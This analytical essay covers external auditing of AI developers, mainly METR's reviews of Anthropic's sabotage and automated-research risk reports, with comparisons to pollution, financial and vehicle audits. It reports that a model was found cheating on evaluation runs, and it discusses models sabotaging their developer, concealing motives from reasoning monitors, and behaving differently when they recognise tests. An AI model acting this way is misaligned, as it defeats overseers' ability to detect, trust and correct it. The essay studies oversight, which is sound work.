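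A high level means the auditor is very confident in the verdict, even if the verdict is that a company's safeguards are terrible. A law that required level 2 audits would therefore set how thoroughly auditors must look, but it would still need a separate rule about which findings should stop a release.

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. At $450,000 and $1 million, the deeper audit costs an extra $550,000. If a missed fault would do $1 billion of harm, the deeper audit is worth the extra money as long as it cuts the chance of missing one by more than about 1 in 1,800. Cost alone is therefore a weak reason for a large developer to stop at level 1. Expertise and the developer's willingness to open its records are scarcer than money.

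They recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also suggest higher levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, a condition that seems to apply to the whole industry. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become achievable by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and agreed on methods. METR's autumn investigation of Anthropic had some features of level 2 but concentrated on a single question.

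### The industry's account of bad evidence

The Frontier Model Forum asks for less. In its August 2025 report, it describes what member companies do or are considering, and acknowledges that there were no prescribed standards at the time. Developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders, and assessors should receive only the minimum information they need. In their letter a year later, after that summer's hacking incidents, the evaluators ask for far more access.

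The report describes three ways for an outsider to check a developer's work, each of which misses something that another could catch.

An assessor can rerun the developer's tests. The Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, such as when a model falls just short of a dangerous level of ability in AI research. Rerunning a test may uncover mistakes in how the developer ran it, or show that small changes to a prompt alter the score, but it won't necessarily reveal that the test was measuring the wrong thing.

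An assessor can also review a test's design without running the test. For example, the assessor can ask whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a biological weapon or just knowledge of microbiology, and whether capture-the-flag challenges measure real hacking ability or just skill at puzzles. This review should catch tests that are too easy to give any warning or too hard to detect a real danger, but not mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test.

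Finally, an assessor can follow the argument from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe. The Forum lists some common errors in such arguments, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, ignoring results that don't fit, assuming what the developer is trying to prove, and underestimating attackers. Many of Zach Stein-Perlman's complaints about developers' reports would fit on this list. The weakness of this kind of review is that the documents describe how safeguards should work, which may not be how they do work.

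A developer could commission only the last kind of review and truthfully say that outsiders had assessed its safety argument. The Forum doesn't require a particular combination, although it suggests that models near or beyond a threshold may need more than one. A reviewer could still use the Forum's list of errors to reject a bad argument, and a member company might find it awkward to object.

STREAM and other reporting standards address a narrower problem, developers' disclosure of details such as the number of attempts and the tools the model had. Audit Cards, a proposed format for evaluation reports, includes context such as who did the evaluation and what access they had. A developer can meet a reporting standard with a poor test, but readers are then much more likely to notice that it was poor.

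### METR's questions about loss of control

METR published its proposal on 14 October 2026, the day before Anthropic announced its embedded evaluators. The proposal covers alignment, control, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR wants to give the public better evidence about what happens inside AI developers, since outsiders see very little of it.

To assess alignment, METR proposes to analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training might be suppressing evidence of something worse. METR had the same worry about the successors to GPT-5.6 Sol. Because training might hide such evidence, fewer incidents aren't enough to show that a model behaves better.

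For the questions about control, METR would examine whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. A year without a known disaster would be weak evidence that they couldn't, because the agents may not have tried, or may have succeeded unnoticed. The third part covers how much automation is accelerating the growth of AI capabilities inside the company.

When something goes wrong, METR would read transcripts, interview employees and study the training that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide. Reuters reports that METR also wants private interviews, prompt publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

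The proposal is more useful to a reviewer than a general demand for rigour because it identifies facts that seem reassuring but should carry little weight. It would inform the public, but someone would still have to decide how much doubt about control is acceptable before a developer may go ahead.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy it wrote itself. Two reviews of its August 2026 report show how much the reviews that companies call external can vary.

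Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed about two weeks later. For this review, METR had a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could reveal that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models was low. It also thought the models might plausibly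 have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

Either review would satisfy a policy that simply required external review. The second had far more evidence and better terms, but METR could still say only that a threshold crossing was plausible. More access might not have settled the question, because the answer also depends on how precisely Anthropic defined the threshold.

### Laws and pledges

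The EU Code goes further on the quality of evidence than most of the other texts. Companies that sign it promise to evaluate models with scientific rigour, to make the results reproducible, and to match their elicitation to what realistic misusers could manage. This gives a reviewer grounds to reject a low-effort capability test. The Code is much less clear on outside evaluators, who should get "appropriate" access, but it doesn't define what that means in practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act is legally binding whether or not a company signs.

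California governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on evaluators in September 2026. SB 813 sets standards for independent verification organisations, which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. California laws normally take effect in the January after they are signed, but the duties they impose can start later.

Neither law defined an adequate audit. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether to set standards for one, and whether to require embedded evaluators at the most advanced companies. California therefore legislated on who the auditors are before deciding whether to define adequate auditing. In Congress, the proposed Frontier Act would make testing a federal requirement, but it had not yet received a committee vote in October.

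Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge, in late September and committed to independent external auditors. Tom's Guide notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

OpenAI says its November agreements with four assessors fulfil its commitments under the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz finds this plausible but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access. If he is right, the Accord requires less than OpenAI had already promised.

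### The case for leaving the standard open

The best argument for vague standards is that nobody yet knows what good evidence looks like. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that it is too early to talk about verifying and auditing developers' claims. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

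Government bodies have been cautious for similar reasons. In 2025 NIST, the American standards agency, proposed a framework for AI testing that would avoid prescribing particular methods because they were changing so quickly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which includes nine countries and the EU, used to be a network of AI safety institutes. It has since shifted its focus to strengthening the science of evaluation, which suggests that its members think the science needs improving.

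A rule that required a particular test could easily go wrong. Suppose a regulator considered a model safe to release if it scored below 50% on ExploitGym, the benchmark with many impossible targets. If 35% of the targets are impossible, a model could solve three-quarters of the rest and still be considered safe, with a score just under 49%. Correcting the mistake might then require a change in the law.

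Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. He thinks this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. A checklist could therefore lead some careful developers to do worse work, while slightly improving the work of the worst ones.

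### The case against

If the rules of a voluntary scheme don't set a standard, the developer usually will. California lawmaker Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will test their models mainly to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. She and O'Shaughnessy may both be right. A legal minimum encourages developers to do only the minimum, but that could still be better than what a careless developer would do otherwise.

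Standards that developers set for themselves may also become weaker together, because several companies' safety policies measure risk relative to what competitors are doing. If each of ten releases carries 10% more risk than the last, none will look much worse than its predecessor, but the tenth will carry about 2.6 times as much risk as the model before the first. Comparing each release with a fixed outside standard would reveal the cumulative increase.

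The immaturity of the science is also an odd reason to accept weak evidence of safety. If nobody can reliably measure whether a model would evade human control, developers can't be confident that their own model wouldn't. Their ignorance may be excusable, but it should make their conclusions more tentative. It doesn't by itself justify releasing the model, because that decision depends on who bears the burden of proof.

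Cotra proposes making the evidence public, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgements that outsiders can't examine. This seems right, and it makes redactions more harmful than they look. When a developer hides the evidence behind a conclusion, other researchers lose the chance to learn what good evidence would have been.

Uncertainty about methods is a much stronger reason to avoid fixed tests and pass marks than to relax basic rules of reasoning. A reviewer can ask a developer to write down in advance which result would change its mind, and to show that its procedure detects the ability being tested in a model known to have it. Neither request depends on a benchmark that may soon be obsolete.

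Developers could do the minimum here too by choosing an unreasonably high threshold or a reference model whose abilities are very easy to bring out. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that evaluators share their results so they can judge the quality of each other's work. Competing evaluators would have the expertise to spot an easy reference model and a reason to point it out.

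## What happened when reviewers found the evidence inadequate

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about its own models several times and published its objections, so there is some direct evidence of what a critical reviewer achieves. In the first three reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but was less satisfied with the evidence each time.

### The pilot sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which the company published in October 2025, concluded that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that help cause a later catastrophe. Both models were already in public use, and Anthropic described the exercise as practice for obligations it might later have under its safety policy.

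Anthropic considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It then made three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work; that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks; and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The evidence included capability tests, an alignment audit and the behaviour of the released models.

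METR's main objection in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was that a model might have learned not to mention a bad motive. It would then never need to work out in writing how to hide one, and anyone monitoring its written reasoning would see very little. METR also thought Anthropic was too confident that evaluation awareness hadn't distorted its alignment tests. Some smaller objections were about evidence that wasn't relevant to the claim. For example, Anthropic had cited how easily malicious prompts could trick Opus 4 as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans, but METR thought the two were almost unrelated.

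METR nevertheless found the evidence strong enough overall to support the conclusion. By then Anthropic had revised its report in response to earlier comments. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, including some new ones.

METR's most valuable contribution was probably to question Anthropic about the model's training. When METR asked it to confirm a list of assumptions, Anthropic at first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to make its reasoning look innocent. METR asked for details, and Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. If METR had accepted the first answer, Anthropic might have continued to believe it.

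METR couldn't check everything in this way. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies.

### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report

In early 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, a considerably more capable model. METR reviewed the 11 February version of the report and a revised version from 3 March.

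In the later of these, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, one major objection is that the alignment tests may not have been sensitive enough. Many used artificial scenarios, which METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise as tests. METR also knew of mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. For instance, while measuring time horizons, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't used identical methods for the two models. METR suspected there might be other misbehaviour nobody had found, and marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide dangerous goals from the assessment.

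The other major objection concerned how capable the model was. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In October, METR had already recommended finding ways to establish an upper limit on what models could do on tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours, and making more advance predictions of their performance. In March it complained that there was very little evidence for an upper limit and a lack of predictions that a test could refute. It believed that suitable tests were still feasible, which would mean the weakness was avoidable.

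METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it was more confident in this because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic display of new abilities.

Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had mainly considered how reinforcement learning might give a model dangerous goals, although earlier stages of training could do so too. METR kept both of its major objections. Anthropic had received METR's draft on 25 February and returned the revised report six days later, which is enough time to improve an argument but not to run many new experiments.

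Anthropic's private answers didn't always reassure METR. The company disclosed that its experiments on one test of covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than the company had reported. This disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to think other experiments in the report had unnoticed problems.

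### A survey of 16 employees

METR's next review, in May, was mainly about the survey. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It treated AI research as an early indicator for the other fields because it understood that field best.

The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. At first, three of the 16 employees said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about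 the model on reflection.

METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim. Its two versions of the review contain six objections to the survey.

| Objection | METR's rating | METR's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| The most sceptical answer available was a chance below 50% | Significant | Offer an answer such as "below 1%", or accept any percentage |
| Employees may misjudge what AI does for their work | Significant | Add other indicators, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency |
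| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one | Significant | Make clear that the answer is missing |
| The title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor | Use neutral wording |
| Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers | Minor | None |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor | Survey more people and describe their access to the model |

METR was right not to treat the small sample as the worst flaw, though it is the most obvious one. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior colleague, they would all have chosen the lowest answer. Anthropic could then have truthfully reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, and asking 1,600 people the same question wouldn't have prevented this.

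The selective follow-up also deserves more weight than its rating suggests. Suppose one in five answers was wrong, among the worrying and reassuring answers alike. Anthropic's messages could have corrected any mistakes among the five worrying answers, but about two of the eleven reassuring answers would also have been wrong, and nobody was looking for those mistakes. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but noted that employees might find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey.

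The wording of the survey probably mattered less. Its title, "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", referred to the stricter safety level that a capable enough model would trigger, and its key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR doubted employees' judgement because users in its trial of AI coding tools had misjudged the tools' effect.

METR learned of the missing answer only because it reviewed the same survey twice. In March it had accepted that all five employees eventually changed their answers to negative ones. During the second review, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but the accurate result was that 15 people had put the chance below 50% and one hadn't directly answered.

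METR also found two gaps in the argument that even a perfect survey would not have closed. Anthropic hadn't shown that AI would automate AI research before it automated other dangerous kinds of research. It had also ruled out only full automation, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans chose the direction. METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest the second gap mattered, because they describe much faster progress with humans still in charge. Those findings concern newer models, though, so they don't show that Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4.6.

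### A true conclusion without adequate evidence

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but according to its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely only on the evidence in the original risk report. METR's own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research on its own in the most important fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any of them. Anthropic had also privately shared benchmark results and examples of the model's mistakes, which supported the conclusion.

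A reviewer who asked only whether the risk really was low would therefore have passed the report. An example with made-up numbers shows what this reviewer would have missed. Suppose there is initially a 20% chance that a model can automate research. A survey like Anthropic's gives a reassuring result for 90% of models that lack the ability, but also for 60% of those that have it. After a reassuring result, the chance that the model has the ability is

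0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 14%

Now suppose that if the model could automate research, there would be only a 5% chance of months of public use passing without a credible report of it, and that if it couldn't, there would never be such a report. After months without one, the chance that the model has the ability falls below 1%. Without the survey, it would have fallen to 1.2%. Almost all of the reassurance comes from public use, but the developer will repeat the survey for its next model.

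Evidence from public use also comes too late to help anyone decide whether to release a model, and there is none for models that a company uses only internally. A reviewer deciding in advance would have had to rely much more on the survey.

Public use is better evidence about some risks than others. Millions of users have reasons to try to automate research and to tell people if they succeed, so a lack of such reports is some evidence that the model can't do it. A model that was sabotaging its developer would try to hide it, so the lack of reported incidents is weaker support for the sabotage conclusion that METR accepted in March.

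METR's rating system makes it harder to distinguish the quality of a developer's evidence from METR's own belief in the conclusion. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. If METR already believes the conclusion for other reasons, the developer's evidence can be very poor without any flaw being rated critical. METR acknowledged that it might have rated some of the flaws critical without the outside evidence. It would be clearer to rate the developer's evidence on its own, then state separately whether the reviewer believes the conclusion.

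### Two versions of the same review

METR finished two versions of the May review and shared them with Anthropic on 27 April. The original covers the risk report as it stood then, and the updated version covers the changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

In the updated version, METR dropped the objection about the missing answer and a minor complaint that the risk report had left out the word "modest" when describing improvements to the model's tools. It also said it had no issues with how Anthropic presented the available evidence. But Anthropic needed to change only a few words to resolve these two objections. The survey was as weak as before, and METR kept four significant and three minor objections.

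METR advises people to read the original and lists the differences in an appendix. Publishing both versions is good practice because, if a reviewer publishes only the final one, readers can't see its most successful objections or tell a developer who needed a lot of correction from one who got everything right the first time. For the pilot, METR had mostly just reported how many issues it had dropped.

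### What replaced the survey

Anthropic released its next risk report in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but was noticeably less confident in it, now that its best task-based tests had become too easy for models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

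Later system cards gave numbers for the speed-up, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR added the scores of unreleased models to Anthropic's benchmark index and got 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This calculation is a big improvement on the survey, because someone with the data can redo it and get a different answer. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

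METR's criticism may have contributed to this change, since it had asked in May for earlier indicators of progress. But Anthropic was already monitoring the pace of improvement in February, and it needed to replace its outgrown tests anyway.

The evidence still included employees' opinions. In informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because a more productive employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had thus discounted Anthropic employees' opinions both when they were reassuring and when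 they were alarming, which counts against the suspicion that it favours bad news.

### How much difference the reviews made

Anthropic readily corrected its wording and arguments when METR objected to them, but there are far fewer signs that it did new work. The clearest example of new work is its investigation into training pressure, which it did because METR asked for details. METR also recommended finding an upper limit on models' abilities, which was much more demanding, and was still recommending this five months later.

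Nobody knows what Anthropic would have fixed without METR. A team inside the company also reviewed the reports and may have found some of the same problems. There is no similar company without outside review to compare it with, and Anthropic chose to invite METR. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust hadn't used this authority as of the August report, and he thought it should next time.

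Developers who expect harsh criticism may never ask for a review, and unfavourable reviews may go unpublished. Anthropic could have vetoed the March and May reviews, but a veto would have been conspicuous because METR was free to tell people it was conducting them. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues was also subject to a veto.

No release is known to have depended on any of these verdicts. In the first three cases the models were already in public use, and METR still agreed with the company's overall conclusion. The reviews are good evidence that a persistent reviewer can find mistakes a developer missed and get them corrected. They are much weaker evidence for the incentive models' prediction that developers test more carefully when they expect a strict reviewer.

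### Declining to conclude

A reviewer who finds the evidence inadequate can also refuse to endorse any conclusion. Apollo Research did this with Opus 4.6. It saw no extreme misbehaviour in early tests, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment from the results. Apollo gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic disclosed this when it released the model.

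METR reached a verdict on the same model a few weeks later, despite similar worries about evaluation awareness. The two decisions are compatible because Apollo was judging what its own short tests could establish, whereas METR could also consider Anthropic's internal evidence and what had happened since the release.

METR sometimes declines to judge part of an argument. In the May review, it was uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to consider the risk low. It also didn't look closely at whether AI research was a good early indicator for other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. These gaps are easy to overlook in a document whose summary agrees with the developer's conclusion. Apollo's refusal is harder to mistake for approval, but it didn't delay the release. It could have done so only if someone had decided beforehand that a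 model couldn't be released without a completed assessment.

### When the evaluator writes the report

METR can avoid some of these problems by doing its own assessment. When METR reviews a developer's risk report, the developer has already chosen the claims and most of the evidence. METR chose the questions itself for its Frontier Risk Report on AI agents inside four developers.

METR asked whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm on purpose inside the participating companies. According to its summary in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models and had access to the models' written reasoning. It also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI at work, a much larger group than Anthropic's 16. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose,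 but none had editorial control.

METR's work at Anthropic from August to October examined one question in more depth: how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. METR estimated that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration, though it stressed that this figure was very uncertain. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

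In May METR criticised Anthropic for drawing a conclusion that its published evidence didn't establish. In November METR's own readers had a similar problem, although this time METR had seen the evidence and they hadn't. METR admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic of rapid AI progress who said the report "is missing too much".

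The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. METR published its estimate of the speed-up with the confidence interval, so readers can see how uncertain it is. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop progress from accelerating further. METR reported that it had seen no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but admitted that its understanding of them had changed several times during the assessment and that it wasn't confident in this conclusion. Without the redacted analysis, readers can't judge how much doubt is warranted.

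## What auditing and forensic science show about lenient checking

METR's reviews of Anthropic do not show whether developers test more carefully when they expect a strict reviewer, but other fields have more data. Economists have run a randomised experiment on pollution audits and studied millions of vehicle inspections. Official inquiries in military aviation and the criminal courts have traced how weak evidence got past the people who should have checked it.

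### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit three times, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how badly this system worked before they helped to change it. Plants chose and paid their own auditors. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, but it thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper one cost around $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

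The experiment covered 473 plants. For a random half of them, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. They also arranged backchecks, in which staff from an engineering college arrived unannounced to measure the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a backcheck. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed best with the backchecks earned more. The other plants continued to hire auditors as before.

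Towards the end, the colleges also measured pollution at some of the plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. For particulates (soot and dust), the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. Seventy-three percent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The auditors seem to have made up figures that were low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which makes sense if the auditors were saving themselves the trouble of measuring.

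Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors signing up can't fully explain the improvement, which is what the incentive models predict. The legal limits were the same for both groups, so the old system was lenient because of who hired the auditors and how rarely anyone checked them, not because the standard was low.

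Plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, although the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extreme readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because more honest audits changed a plant's behaviour mainly where a bad result had serious consequences. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% when pollution was over ten times the limit.

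### Which part of the package worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They doubt that some of these changes would have worked alone. Auditors could have accepted a higher fee without doing more work, and backchecks would have been a weak deterrent if plants could still choose lenient auditors.

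The evidence on the separate parts of the new system is weaker. Auditors' reported pollution levels rose abruptly, by about 0.26 standard deviations, when the accuracy bonus began in the second year. Auditors who had recently been backchecked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, apparently because they realised that someone might check their work there too.

The bonus looks too small to have worked by itself. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about $520 to an auditor's costs. An auditor who did the work and earned the top rate would have kept $530, while one who skipped it and earned the bottom rate would have kept $700. If those averages are about right, auditors who cared only about this year's money would still have cheated. The auditors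 probably also feared losing future work or their licence. The prospect of future work may likewise be a stronger incentive for AI evaluators than any fine reviewers could realistically impose.

### Inspecting the financial auditors

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's biggest accounting firms, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other work. Andersen lost its clients after the scandal and had almost disappeared by the end of 2002. Leniency cost the firm far more than Enron paid it, but this risk evidently didn't deter it. The partners handling Enron may have thought exposure unlikely, or they may have stood to lose more personally by upsetting a big client than by going along with it.

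Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors, whose profession had previously regulated itself. *PCAOB international inspections* explains that the board inspects registered firms every year or every three years, including foreign firms that audit companies traded in US markets. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so research on the board helps answer a question the Gujarat experiment left open, which is whether inspection does any good when the client still hires the auditor.

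The most convincing study, *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016), compares foreign audit firms whose clients were listed in the United States. The board could inspect some of these firms but not others, because their governments forbade it. The firms open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business, and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often. Their clients also did less earnings management, which means adjusting the accounts to make profits look better or steadier. Lamoreaux saw no difference between the two groups before inspections began, and found the effect both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one.

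This isn't a randomised experiment, so the countries that kept inspectors out may have changed in other ways at the same time. Auditors could also have issued more warnings because they had become gloomier rather than more accurate. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* addresses the second problem. It finds that when inspectors reported more faults in audits of companies' internal controls, auditors issued more adverse opinions, including to clients who deserved them because their accounts contained errors at the time. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that the auditors were doing more work.

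Investors seem to have trusted companies' earnings reports more once auditors came under public oversight. The new regime reached companies at different times, depending on their auditors and the ends of their financial years. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, by Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, used these differences to show that share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news after oversight began. The study measures trust rather than accuracy, but it supports the idea that an evaluator's good opinion is worth more when readers know that somebody checks the evaluator.

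No comparable body inspects AI evaluators. METR reviews Anthropic's reasoning, but nobody routinely checks METR's files to see whether its own work was careful. An inspector with confidential access could do so even when the published version is redacted. The accounting evidence suggests this kind of inspection would be worth trying before anyone solves the harder problem of who should pay.

### Vehicle inspectors and their rivals

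In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions and are supposed to fail those with faulty emission controls. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can compete by being lenient instead of by charging less. A driver whose car passes is more likely to come back, and repairs earn a garage far more than the test fee.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 garages and other test stations. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise in the pass rate of 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more rival meant that about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. Stations that tested only their owners' fleets, such as police cars, had no customers to lose and didn't respond to nearby rivals.

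A difference between older and newer cars suggests that cheating caused much of the effect. Mechanics can cheat by erasing a car's stored fault codes shortly before a test, but this also resets several indicators that take time to recover, and a car fails if too many are still unset. The rules allowed two unset indicators for cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one for newer cars, so it was harder to pass a newer car fraudulently. Each extra rival raised the pass rate for older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones.

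Competition therefore did little damage where the test was hard to manipulate. A reviewer of AI evaluations may not be able to stop developers from shopping for a friendly evaluator, but could make this less useful by insisting on raw transcripts and tasks that the evaluator can't easily adjust.

A tougher pass mark isn't enough to make checking rigorous. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied what happened when a state lowered its limit on car emissions. More than half of the cars that the new limit should have put at risk of failing passed immediately. Readings also clustered on the passing side of the limit, much as they had in Gujarat. In the theory of persuasion, a higher standard forces an evaluator to use a better test, but the theory assumes that nobody can falsify the result.

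AI developers currently have very few capable evaluators to choose from, so this kind of competition is less dangerous now than it may become. California's new register of AI auditors could give them more choice. In New York, newly opened garages responded to rivals much more strongly than established ones did, and most of the garages that closed had been testing cars for less than two years. A new AI evaluator looking for its first clients might face similar pressure. But limiting the number of evaluators would leave readers dependent on the judgement of two or three organisations.

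In 2010 New York State carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Bennett and colleagues don't measure how much worse things would have been without the audits, so their results are a warning about customer pressure rather than a test of auditing.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Charles Haddon-Cave had led the official inquiry, and its 2009 report, the *Nimrod Review*, is largely about how a safety case had missed this danger.

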